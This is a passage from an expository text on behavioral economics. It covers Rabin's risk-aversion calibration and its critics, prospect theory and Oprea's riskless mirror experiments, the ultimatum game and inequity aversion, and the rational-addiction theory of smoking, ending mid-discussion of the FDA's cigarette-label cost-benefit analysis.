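The square-root curve corresponds to a γ of 0.5. If the household has $200,000 in wealth, it would need a γ of about 400 to prefer the lower deductible. With that γ, it would refuse to risk $350 on a coin toss, however large the prize. Sydnor's own estimates were also in the hundreds.

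### Whether people refuse at every level of wealth

Rabin's logic is sound, so critics examined his premises. Earlier experiments had shown that many people dislike small bets, but had not tested whether the same person would still dislike them when richer. Harrison and colleagues tested this with a design that Cox and Sadiraj had proposed. They gave 590 students at Georgia State University 28 choices between a certain sum and a gamble. One choice was between $15 for certain and a coin toss for $7 or $25. Another added $120 to each amount, so the student could take $135 or toss a coin for $127 or $145.

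The students took the safe option less often as the certain sum grew. The model that Harrison and colleagues fitted puts the rate at 68 per cent when the sum was $15, 56 per cent at $30, 38 per cent at $120 and 33 per cent at $135. Rabin's premise was therefore false for these students, so the absurd conclusion doesn't follow for them.

This is a rather odd defence of expected utility, though, because the theory concerns total wealth, and $120 is a small addition to whatever a student already owns. For the theory to explain the result, the utility curve of each of the 590 students would have to bend sharply and then straighten within about $100, at exactly the level of wealth that student had that day. More likely, the students compared an $8 loss with the $15 or $135 on the screen and ignored their bank balances, much as Savage's car buyer compared the price of the radio with the price of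 the car.

In *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2012) found evidence more favorable to expected utility theory in a game show with prizes above half a million dollars. Players were nearly indifferent to risk when the stakes were small and averse to it when they were large. Rabin's theorem implies this pattern for anyone who maximizes the expected utility of wealth and makes sensible choices about large bets. The average γ was about 1. But a few hundred dollars may look trivial to someone playing for half a million, and home insurance customers do not treat such sums as unimportant. For the largest stakes, rival theories fitted the players' choices as well as expected utility did.

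### Counting changes in wealth instead of wealth

Cox and Sadiraj mainly object that the axioms of expected utility don't specify what the prizes are. Economists usually take them to be levels of total wealth, but they could be amounts of income, which here means what a person wins or loses on the bet, as auction theorists often assume. A person's wealth then doesn't enter the calculation, so refusing the small bet at every level of wealth carries no more information than refusing it once.

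Their example is a person who loses 0.9 units of utility for every dollar lost and gains y^0.9 units from winning y dollars, when y is above 1. This person will risk $100 only for a chance to win at least $149, and so refuses a bet that offers $110. To risk $1,680, the person wants a chance to win about $3,411, which is cautious but not absurd.

The Dutch decision theorist Peter Wakker has answered that anyone who takes this route has already abandoned expected utility of wealth. Cox and Sadiraj's own example supports him. Suppose an employer gives the person $1,000 and then offers either $500 more or a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing. The $500 is worth about 269 units and the toss about 251, so they take the $500. Now suppose the employer gives them $2,000 and makes them either hand back $500 or toss a coin to decide whether they hand back $1,000 or nothing. The person is now indifferent,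 because losses count at a flat rate. Yet both choices are between ending up $1,500 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up $1,000 or $2,000 richer.

Economists call this reference dependence, which means valuing outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point. It lets economists keep the axioms, but those who judge a policy by where people end up must now also ask where those people thought they started.

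Giving up the independence axiom does not solve the problem if utility still depends on final wealth. In 2008 Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal extended the calibration argument to such theories. A theory that accommodates Allais's gambles can therefore still imply the kind of absurd choices about large bets that Rabin's theorem describes.

### Prospect theory

The best-known repair was already two decades old. Kahneman and Tversky had built prospect theory around reference dependence in 1979. In its usual form, people value a gain or loss of x dollars by the function

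v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

Alpha (α) is normally below 1, so the curve flattens in both directions and a second $100 matters less than the first. Lambda (λ) is normally above 1, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called loss aversion.

If α is 0.9, λ is 2 and each side of the coin counts as one half, winning $110 adds 68.7 units and losing $100 subtracts 2 × 63.1, or 126.2, so the person refuses Rabin's small bet. They would accept it if the prize were above $216, and they would risk $1,680 for a prize above about $3,630. The required prize is 2.16 times the loss at any stake. If utility instead depends on total wealth, and the person refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, that ratio must rise to infinity as the stake grows.

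Cox and Sadiraj replied that prospect theory can have the same problem. Suppose that, for every sum above $75, a person prefers that sum for certain to a coin toss that would lower it by $75 or raise it by $110. All the outcomes are gains, so loss aversion does not apply. With the usual weights for a coin toss, the person must then prefer $6,000 for certain to a toss between $4,000 and any prize, however large. Cox and Sadiraj did not claim that people have such preferences. When the Georgia students faced choices of this kind, they stopped refusing the toss as the certain sum grew, which somewhat weakens the objection to prospect theory.

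The theory also replaces probabilities with weights. People act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller, which helps to explain Allais's gambles. The theory predicts what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. People take risks for unlikely gains, as when they buy lottery tickets, but avoid risk when a gain is likely. With losses, they avoid risk when the loss is unlikely and gamble to escape it when it is likely.

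The probability weights matter a good deal for insurance, where loss aversion may not help explain people's choices. The extra premium and the uncovered repair bill are both losses, so λ multiplies both sides and cancels out. The household in the earlier example pays $100 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing $500. Even if it values losses in plain dollars, it must treat that chance as if it were at least 20 per cent. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* fits a structural model to households' choices of car and home deductibles and reports a small degree of standard risk aversion, no loss aversion and heavy weighting of small probabilities.

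Those choices cannot show whether a household overweights a risk it understands or overestimates how common claims are. If it overestimates the claim rate, an adviser might change its mind by telling it the true figure.

### The same pattern without any risk

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) raised the possibility that much of the pattern has little to do with risk. Oprea asked people to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. Under the lottery rule, a computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. Under what Oprea called the mirror rule, it opened all the boxes and paid the total divided by 100, so this set paid $22.50 for certain.

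Attitudes to risk can't affect what a mirror is worth, so any valuation other than $22.50 is a mistake. In the main experiment, 184 online subjects valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. For each one, they went down a list of guaranteed sums that rose in one-dollar steps and marked where they would switch from the boxes to the cash. Some subjects saw the lotteries first and others saw the mirrors first.

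The fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Subjects undervalued the set with 90 full boxes and overvalued the set with 10, although neither involved any chance. Loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong in the mirrors. To measure it, Oprea had subjects choose between nothing and a set of 100 boxes, in which 50 each took away $10 and 50 each paid a larger sum. If the larger sum is $14, the mirror pays the average, $2, for certain, so someone who insists on a sum above $14 is turning down a certain gain of $2.

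People who departed furthest from expected value in the lotteries also tended to do so in the mirrors, with a correlation of 0.68. Only 14 per cent of subjects showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, which is the simplest prediction of a theory based on tastes for risk. Oprea concluded that people find it troublesome to combine many amounts into one value, so they use shortcuts that happen to produce the patterns in prospect theory. The patterns persisted when Oprea used 4 boxes instead of 100, so hard arithmetic is probably not the whole cause. They were somewhat weaker in mirrors among students playing for five times as much money.

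### Confused subjects or complicated bets

Another explanation is that the subjects did not understand the mirrors. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) found that 75 per cent of the subjects made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median subject valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

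Simonsohn described a further problem on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. People who stop paying attention tend to answer near the middle of the list. That is too high when 10 of the 100 boxes contain $25, which makes the average $2.50, and too low when 90 do. Careless answers therefore look like the fourfold pattern for gains. They would also explain the correlation, since a person who is careless about mirrors is probably careless about lotteries. Carelessness was common, as about 21 per cent of subjects valued a small chance of a prize more than a large chance of the same prize, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

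Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the result depended on using the median. Among subjects who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still departed from the correct valuation in the direction of prospect theory, in every task. Both the median and the average results are correct, because about half of these subjects valued the mirrors correctly and most of the others erred in the same direction. Oprea also pointed out that the questions were meant to teach. Subjects had to correct each mistake before going on, and the error rate on mirrors fell by more than half over the course of the questions.

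That is a good reply to the charge that most subjects mistook mirrors for lotteries. It is a weaker reply to the point about careless answers, because they would move the average in the same direction. Even among subjects who made no comprehension errors, 12 per cent valued a small chance of a prize more than a large chance of it.

Simple choices between two options avoid the problem, because random answers pull the results towards an even split, away from what prospect theory predicts. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. In a 2025 experiment that Simonsohn describes, George Wu found large differences between the two. His subjects took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors.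 Even with lotteries, only about half of them took a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of winning, which prospect theory predicts most people would take.

Oprea's mirrors show that a standard way of measuring attitudes to risk can produce the fourfold pattern when there is no risk. They are much weaker evidence that the same thing explains most earlier findings for prospect theory, because these subjects' answers were so much noisier than those in earlier studies. Complexity does seem to matter more widely. Across a million decisions in about 11,000 choice problems, people chose less consistently when the gambles were more complex, which can make them look more averse to risk than they are.

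In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that people may treat riskless mirrors of lotteries much as they treat the lotteries themselves, but denies that this counts against prospect theory. He points out that Kahneman and Tversky based their value function partly on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, none of which involves gambling. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". If the theory was always meant to describe errors, finding the same errors elsewhere supports it. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea agrees that prospect theory is descriptive, but says that economists have long been unsure what it describes.

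Part of this quarrel is about the meaning of "preference". Oprea uses the word for the ranking that should count when economists judge someone's welfare, whereas most economists use it for whatever people choose. On Oprea's reading, policymakers should give no weight to loss aversion or distorted probabilities. Wakker thinks prospect theory can help them do this by estimating the distortions and removing them to recover what people really want. This requires a way to tell distortions from tastes. By March 2026 economists were comparing three methods for identifying which risky choices a person could improve, and the methods gave different answers.

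## People who turn down free money because the split is unfair

In the ultimatum game, a stranger offers someone a share of a sum of money, and if that person says no, neither of them gets anything. People quite often say no, although this means giving up money they were certain to get. Disputes about risky choices are often about whether people understood the gamble, but there is very little to misunderstand in this game.

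### Working back from the last move

Suppose two strangers have $10 to divide in whole dollars. One of them, the proposer, offers part of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. They play only once.

To predict the result, economists start from the last decision and work backwards, a method they call backward induction. Assume that both players care only about their own money and that each knows this about the other. A responder who gets an offer of $1 can have $1 or nothing, and so accepts. The same is true of any larger offer. The proposer can foresee this, and sees that offering $5 would give away $4 for no reason. The proposer therefore offers $1 and keeps $9. (There is also a solution in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder, who has nothing to lose, accepts.)

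If the responder plans to refuse anything below $5 and the proposer expects this, the proposer's best offer is $5, and this too is an equilibrium. Backward induction rules it out because a responder who wants only money would not carry out the threat if actually offered $1.

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment, in which German subjects divided between 4 and 10 marks. According to Falk's summary in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the 21 proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and seven offered half. When they played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only two offered half. Responders refused five of the 21 offers.

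The refusals are harder to explain with the selfish model than the offers. A selfish proposer who expects the responder to refuse a low offer will make a decent one. To find out how much of the generosity comes from fear of refusal, experimenters use the dictator game, in which the second player must accept whatever the first gives. Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* describes a 1994 version in which about 20 per cent of dictators gave nothing, 60 per cent gave something less than half, and 20 per cent gave half. Fear of refusal therefore accounts for some but not all of the generosity.

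### Larger sums and other societies

Economists were reluctant to give up the selfish prediction because of experiments played for a few marks. Samuelson (2005), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, lists many experiments that varied the stakes, the country, the players' anonymity and their experience. The table shows some of the results that Fehr and Schmidt collected on stakes. A "very low" offer is one below 20 per cent of the sum, or below 25 per cent in the Slovak experiments.

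| Sum to divide | Number of offers | Offers of 40 to 50 per cent | Very low offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, $10 | 24 | 83% | 0% |
| United States, $100 | 27 | 74% | 4% |
| Indonesia, 40,000 rupiah | 35 | 66% | 0% |
| Indonesia, 200,000 rupiah | 37 | 57% | 5% |
| Slovakia, 60 crowns | 240 | 75% | 0.4% |
| Slovakia, 1,500 crowns | 250 | 69% | 8% |

The larger Indonesian sum was worth three months' income to the players, and most proposers still offered close to half. But these experiments provide little evidence on whether responders would refuse a small share of a large sum, because hardly any of them received such an offer. Only two of 37 offers were that small in one case, and one of 27 in another.

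In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tested the objection about stakes in India, with much larger sums and a design that produced many low offers. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to refuse the same percentage, and the refusal rate approached zero. The objection was partly right. The selfish model describes responders quite well when a refusal is expensive enough, but it still fails for smaller sums.

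Nearly all the early subjects were also university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with a day or two's wages at stake (*In Search of Homo Economicus*, 2001). The selfish model failed in every society, though in different ways.

| Group | Average offer | Refusals, all offers | Refusals, offers of 20 per cent or less |
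|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza, Tanzania (small camps) | 27% | 8 of 29 | 5 of 16 |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 8 |

Tsimané responders acted just as the selfish model predicts, but proposers offered far more than they needed to. Among the Hadza, proposers fit the model, offering close to the amount that would earn them the most given how often responders refused, but responders turned down substantial sums.

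Henrich and colleagues think people played the game as they would a familiar situation. Aché hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp for others to find and share. Among the Au and the Gnau, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, and responders there refused offers above half about as readily as low ones. Average offers were higher in societies where people gained more from working together and in those that relied more on markets. These two factors explained 68 per cent of the variation, but the sample included only a handful of societies, and the researchers had ranked them on both factors themselves.

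### Whether refusing is a mistake

Confusion is a less likely explanation here than for Oprea's boxes. Henrich and colleagues tested whether people understood the game and excluded those who seemed not to. Practice also does not remove the pattern. In an experiment that Alvin Roth and three colleagues ran in four countries, 70 per cent of offers in the final round were still between 40 and 50 per cent of the money.

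A subtler version of the objection is that responders learn too slowly. Refusing $1 out of $10 costs the responder $1 but the proposer $9. Proposers may therefore learn to avoid low offers long before responders learn to accept them, even if everyone wants only money. Roth and Ido Erev published a learning model of this kind in 1995.

Henrich and colleagues report that people in richer countries who refuse money typically do not regret it once they have thought about it. In interviews with experimenters, people who have refused a positive offer usually say that they had aims other than making money, and do not call the refusal an error. Some of them, though, may have refused in a moment of anger and given a nobler reason afterward.

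A responder who refuses $2 can still be rational, because this person would rather both players got nothing than have $2 while the other has $8. It is easy to write an expected-utility function for that preference, though none fits the usual choices between Allais's gambles. A rational-agent model leaves open what people care about. The prediction that responders would accept $2 failed because economists had added the assumption that people want only money for themselves.

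The responder would therefore be worse off, by their own ranking, if an adviser made them take the $2.

### A price on inequality

Fehr and Schmidt replaced the assumption about money and kept the rest of the model. If a player receives x dollars and the other player receives y, the first player's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The term max(y − x, 0) is how far behind the player is, or zero if they are not behind. Alpha (α) measures how much they dislike being behind, and beta (β) how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt called this dislike of unequal payoffs *inequity aversion*, though other economists often call it inequality aversion. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind bothers people at least as much as being ahead, and that β is at least 0 and below 1. A person with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead.

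Now take an offer of 20 per cent, which is $2 out of $10. If the responder accepts, they are $6 behind, so

U = 2 − 6α

If they refuse, both players have nothing and U is 0. The responder therefore refuses when α is above one-third. With an α of 0.25, accepting is worth 0.5 and they take the money. With an α of 0.5, accepting is worth −1 and they refuse. In general, a responder refuses any share smaller than

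α / (1 + 2α)

This threshold rises with α but never reaches a half.

Even a selfish proposer has reason to make a good offer to people who reject unfair splits. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 per cent of responders accept anything, 30 per cent want at least a quarter of the money, 30 per cent at least a third, and 10 per cent at least four-ninths. A selfish proposer with $10 to divide would then do best by offering a third, which earns $6 on average, compared with about $3 from offering almost nothing.

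| Offer | Responders who accept | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 30% | about $3.00 |
| $2.50 | 60% | $4.50 |
| $3.33 | 90% | $6.00 |
| $4.44 | 100% | $5.56 |

The selfish proposer offers a third. Only proposers with a β above 0.5 offer half out of dislike for being ahead, because each $1 they give up narrows the gap by $2.

The formula implies that dictators should give either nothing or half, but most in the 1994 experiment gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggested that replacing the formula's straight line with a curve would fix this. The formula also cannot account for the Au and Gnau responders who refused offers of more than half, since an offer to them could carry obligations not reflected in its cash value.

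The linear model also conflicts with the later evidence from India. Multiplying every amount by 1,000 multiplies U by 1,000 and leaves its sign unchanged, so under this model a responder who refuses $2 out of $10 must also refuse $2,000 out of $10,000, which few people would do. A curved function might help here too, if the dislike of falling behind grew more slowly than the money.

A more basic doubt is whether people object to the inequality or to the proposer's intentions. If a computer had picked the 20 per cent split at random, the formula would predict the same response, but a person who refuses in order to punish greed would have no reason to refuse. Rabin had modelled such motives in 1993. Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter but left them out of their formula because Rabin's model was hard to use and covered only two players.

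### Markets where fairness makes no difference

The selfish model can predict very well when people compete. Roth and colleagues also ran a game in which nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept or refuse only the highest offer. In all four countries, the responder was getting everything after five or six rounds.

Fehr and Schmidt showed that when several proposers compete for one responder, they should bid the offer up to the full $10, however much the players dislike inequality. Suppose the highest offer so far is $6. A proposer who has offered less will get nothing and end up behind both the winner and the responder. Offering slightly more than $6 would earn that proposer almost $4. Holding back would not make the split any fairer, because the responder would accept another proposer's offer instead. The same reasoning applies to every proposer until the offer reaches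 $10.

Competition among responders had a similar effect in a smaller French experiment from 1997, in which one proposer made a single offer to five responders and the computer picked one of those who accepted. By the fifth round, 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept an offer of nothing, and the average offer had fallen to 15 per cent. The slow-learning explanation does not easily account for this. Responders learned to accept within five rounds, although refusing a small offer cost them even less than in the ordinary game, since they would probably not have been picked anyway.

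Friedman's as-if defence works well for these markets. The inequality model helps to show that people in them behave as if they were selfish because no single person can bring about a fair result. The defence would be less reliable if the rules changed. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a version in which the responder may choose any offer and the chosen proposer can then withdraw it, so that nobody gets any money. The selfish model predicts the same result as before. In the inequality model, a responder may prefer an offer of half to a higher one, because a proposer left with the smaller share might withdraw the offer.

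Fehr and Schmidt expected fairness to matter more in labour markets than in most markets for goods, because an underpaid worker can take the job and then do as little as possible. In an experiment by Fehr and two colleagues, workers competed for jobs and then decided how hard to work. A model that assumes people are selfish predicts minimal wages and effort. Instead, firms offered substantial wages, and better-paid workers worked harder.

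### Choosing parameters that fit

If economists can add any taste they like to a model, they can explain almost any choice after the fact. Fehr and Schmidt tried to avoid this by using one distribution of α and β for several different games. Their critics thought they had picked the distribution already knowing the results it had to explain.

The argument relied on public good games, in which each member of a group can put money into a shared pot. Typically, each dollar contributed pays 40 cents to every member, including the contributor, who therefore loses 60 cents. In the final rounds of such games, about 73 per cent of people contributed nothing, close to the selfish prediction. When Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to punish one another, about 80 per cent contributed everything.

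A person who withholds a dollar while everyone else contributes gains 60 cents and pulls a dollar ahead of the others. They will keep contributing only if β, their dislike of being ahead, is at least 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt assigned a β of exactly 0.6 to the 40 per cent of people who split the money equally as proposers. Shaked (2006) pointed out in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* that an equal split shows only that β is 0.5 or more. Fehr and Schmidt already had the results from the punishment game, and Shaked argued that they could not claim to explain those results with a number chosen to fit them. They had also assumed that the people who most disliked being ahead strongly disliked being behind, which the ultimatum data could not show.

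Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the case to argue for stricter standards in the field. They added that Fehr and Schmidt had changed the distribution in later papers, from four types of people to two. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had always said they chose the numbers, and had described the exercise as a crude first test. They said they had reduced the four types to two because the algebra was very tedious with four, and had used the same two in all three later papers. They also objected to Binmore and Shaked's preferred explanation, that people bring social norms into the laboratory. They argued that without a theory of which norm applies when, this explanation could account for any result.

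Shaked was right about the punishment game, because an experiment that helped to choose a parameter cannot also be independent evidence for it. But his criticism does not affect the result for competing proposers, which holds for every permitted α and β, or the evidence that people refuse low offers, which does not depend on the model.

The two sides ended up agreeing on more than their tone suggested. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that inequality aversion did not explain everything, since in other experiments people tried to raise the group's total payoff or to repay kindness and hostility. In their rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked wrote that social preferences were real and that economists had neglected them for too long.

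## Smokers described as carrying out a plan

Fehr and Schmidt explained refused offers by keeping the rational-agent model and changing what people care about. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, economists at the University of Chicago, had taken a similar approach to addiction in 1988. In their theory of rational addiction, heavy smokers know that smoking will harm them and leave them wanting more, but they smoke because they expect it to be worth it overall. The theory seemed to fit cigarette sales fairly well. It also implied that a government cannot help well-informed smokers by taxing cigarettes, although most smokers say they wish they had never started.

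### How a habit enters the model

Becker and Murphy treated past consumption as a stock that builds up and fades:

S(t) = (1 − d) S(t−1) + c(t−1)

S is the stock, c is consumption, and d is the share of the stock that fades each year. If half the stock fades each year, someone who smokes 100 packs a year has a stock of 100 after one year, 150 after two and 175 after three, and it levels off at 200. If they then quit, the stock falls to 100 after a year.

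A larger stock of past smoking makes smoking more enjoyable now but harms the smoker's health. The smoker foresees both effects, picks the path of consumption with the highest exponentially discounted utility, and so sticks to it. The theory can accommodate much behaviour that looks irrational. Levy, Norton and Smith (2016), in *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, give as examples binges, heavier use in stressful times, and quitting all at once.

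To test the theory, economists often use a simple version in which the stock is just last year's smoking. Suppose that smoking adds this much to a person's utility in year t, measured in dollars:

(m + g c(t−1)) c(t) − ½ k c(t)² − h c(t−1) − p(t) c(t)

Here m is the pleasure a newcomer gets from a first pack, and g is the amount that each pack smoked last year adds to the pleasure of each pack this year. The pleasure wears off at a rate k as the packs add up, p is the price, and h is the harm done this year by each pack smoked last year. One more pack today changes this year's utility by m + g c(t−1) − k c(t) − p(t), and next year's by g c(t+1) − h. A planner multiplies next year's part by the discount factor δ and smokes until the two parts sum to zero, which gives

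c(t) = [m − δh + g c(t−1) + δg c(t+1) − p(t)] / k

Smoking today therefore depends on last year's smoking and on next year's. If g is half of k and δ is 0.8, a tax that will cut next year's smoking by 10 packs cuts this year's by 4, before anyone has paid it. The smoker has less reason to keep up a habit that is about to become expensive. A smoker who ignored the future would drop both terms containing δ and smoke as before until the price rose. Economists counted a response to announced price rises as support for the theory because older theories of habit, in which people only look back, predicted no such response.

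In 1994 Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy fitted an equation of this kind to cigarette sales in American states. Past and future consumption both had the positive effect on current consumption that the theory requires. The effect of future consumption divided by that of past consumption should equal δ. The estimates of this ratio ranged from 0.31 to 0.64, as if smokers discounted the future by at least 56 per cent a year. Becker and his colleagues thought their data were too limited to estimate δ precisely.

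### Addicted to milk

In 2004 Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the same method to Canadian data on milk, eggs and oranges. All three appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

The likely cause is that consumption of most things changes slowly. Suppose nobody plans anything, but nine-tenths of any departure from average milk consumption carries over into the next year. About half the sum of last year's and next year's departures is then a very good estimate of this year's. In the addiction equation, past and future milk consumption would therefore seem to raise today's consumption by equal amounts. That would imply a δ of 1, meaning that milk drinkers give next year as much weight as this year.

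Economists knew that future consumption was awkward to include in the equation because it partly depends on current consumption, so they usually replaced it with an estimate based on past and future prices. Auld and Grootendorst found in simulations that the results depended heavily on which prices they used. The method often detected addiction in artificial data that contained none, especially when consumption changed slowly.

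In *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, Dragone and Raggi (2020) proposed a fix. The usual equation is a condition that the smoker's plan must satisfy. They solved for the plan itself, in which today's consumption depends on last year's consumption and on past, present and future prices, but not on future consumption. They estimated the new equation on the same Canadian data. The table gives their estimates, with an approximate 95 per cent margin of error for the last column.

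| | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of this year's price | Effect of next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 | −0.09 | −0.14 (± 0.03) |
| Milk | 0.77 | −0.48 | 0.29 (± 0.33) |
| Eggs | 0.83 | −0.09 | 0.02 (± 0.10) |
| Oranges | 0.75 | −0.63 | 0.14 (± 0.24) |

Of the four goods, only cigarettes pass the test, because they are the only one for which next year's price has an effect clearly different from zero. Canadians bought fewer cigarettes when the price was about to rise, whereas people stocking up would have bought more. The other three goods look like ordinary habits.

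The repair is an improvement, but the evidence that milk is not addictive is rather weak. Milk consumption's estimated response to next year's price is twice the size of the response for cigarettes, and milk fails the test for addiction because the estimate is imprecise. The theory also allows the effect to have either sign, so a more precise estimate of the same size would have counted as evidence that milk is addictive. Dragone and Raggi's method gave few false positives on simulated histories of 500 periods, but the real series begin in the 1960s and contain a few dozen years at most.

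### What smokers say

A rational addict should seldom feel regret and almost never break a resolution. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2014 survey of 1,331 American smokers. Asked whether they would start again if they had it to do over, about 72 per cent said no, 21 per cent did not know, and about 8 per cent said yes. Earlier surveys in several countries had found regret among 79 to 92 per cent of smokers, though they offered a wider choice of answers. When they started smoking, more than half of the 2014 respondents had not thought about how long they would continue.

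Nobody showed these smokers the theory, but they in effect rejected its account of them, because their answers do not describe a plan that is working out.

Regret alone is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. In 1995 Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos published a version of the theory in which people don't know how easily they will become addicted until they try. Some try, get hooked and regret it, although the gamble was reasonable given what they believed. A survey of current smokers would find mostly the people for whom the gamble went badly, because it leaves out everyone who tried cigarettes and gave them up without trouble.

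Failed attempts to quit are harder to explain as part of a plan. According to Nayak and colleagues, almost half of smokers try to quit in a given year, and about 6 per cent of those who try succeed. A smoker might learn from a first failure how hard it is to stop, but would presumably learn less from a fifth.

### The same purchases with the opposite advice

Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi offered an explanation in 2001. They kept most of Becker and Murphy's model, including the stock and the foresight, and added present bias. A present-biased person gives extra weight to whatever happens now:

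U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight on every future period, in addition to the usual discounting. It is unrelated to the β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If β is 1, this is ordinary exponential discounting.

Two hypothetical smokers are each deciding whether to smoke a pack that brings 10 units of pleasure now and 12 units of harm in twenty years. One is merely impatient and discounts exponentially, which shrinks the harm to 8.4 over twenty years. Smoking the pack is worth a net 1.6 units, so this smoker smokes it, as they had planned the day before.

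The other smoker has a δ of 1 and a β of 0.7. On the day, the harm again counts as 8.4, and this person also smokes. But the day before, both the pleasure and the harm were in the future, so β reduced them by the same proportion. The harm looked larger than the pleasure, so the plan was not to smoke. Tomorrow this person will again smoke after planning not to.

A tax worth 2 units a pack would make both smokers stop. The impatient smoker would lose something worth 1.6 units to them, while the present-biased smoker would finally do what they had meant to do. An economist who saw only their purchases could not tell the two apart, just as a feed that optimises for clicks cannot distinguish the clicks people regret from the rest.

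The same difficulty arises with real data. Dragone and Raggi point out that the two models' solutions have the same form, so sales figures cannot sharply distinguish them. Levy and colleagues also found no test that clearly separates rational smokers from present-biased ones. Yet the models imply different cigarette taxes. In Becker and Murphy's model, the tax should cover only the harm smokers do to other people. Gruber and Köszegi would add a charge for the harm smokers do to their own future selves. They put the health cost at $30.45 a pack and the extra tax at between $0.98 and $2.89.

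Their conclusion also depends on judging welfare by the smoker's long-run preferences, which means counting the wish to quit but not the desire for a cigarette now. Most smokers would probably agree with that judgement, given how many try to quit, but it can't be established from sales figures.

In the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. An exponential discounter has no reason to accept. About 11 per cent of the smokers accepted, and those offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not. The low take-up is hard to reconcile with present bias unless many present-biased people don't realise they are. Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found that people likely to smoke reported being happier after cigarette taxes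 rose, which also fits present bias better than rational addiction.

### A success that its users doubted

The Norwegian economist Ole Rogeberg used rational addiction as his main example in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004). He argued that economists had treated a wildly implausible theory as possibly true of addicts, and had used it to judge policy, without testing its central claims. He said they defended what assumptions they could with plausible stories and ignored the rest. His objection is strongest against the theory's conclusions about welfare. A smoker who takes news of a coming tax as a prompt to cut down is responding to a future price, but has not worked out the best path of lifetime consumption.

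Rogeberg and Hans Olav Melberg later surveyed researchers who had published on the theory. Most considered it a success that showed the power of economic reasoning, but most also thought the evidence for it was weak. They disagreed about what evidence would support it and what it implied for policy.

The theory's prediction that smokers respond to price rises they expect has held up better than the rest of it. Gruber and Köszegi, who reject the theory's conclusion about taxes, studied American states where a cigarette tax had passed but not yet taken effect. Sales rose in the meantime as people stocked up, but smoking fell. This is better evidence than a correlation between smoking and next year's price in annual data, because the smokers could have known the tax was coming. An economist who only wants to forecast how an announced tax will affect smoking can therefore fairly defend the model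 on as-if grounds, but that defence does not extend to the claim that the tax makes smokers worse off.

### A deduction for lost pleasure

American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations, so in 2010 one of them had to put a dollar value on the disagreement. Congress had told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to put large pictures of the effects of smoking on cigarette packs. The agency could estimate how many people the pictures would dissuade from smoking and what their extra years of healthy life were worth. But these people would also lose the enjoyment they got from smoking. Economists call this loss *forgone consumer surplus*. Consumer surplus is the value of a good to its buyers beyond what they pay for it.

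If smokers are rational and fully informed, the loss is at least as large as the health gain. Someone who knowingly accepts $30 of harm to smoke a pack must expect at least $30 of enjoyment on top of the price. If they overlook part of the harm, the answer depends on how much. Levy and colleagues give expressions for the health gain and the gain in welfare when demand is a straight line. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the health gain that is left after subtracting the lost enjoyment:

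(b − t/2) / s

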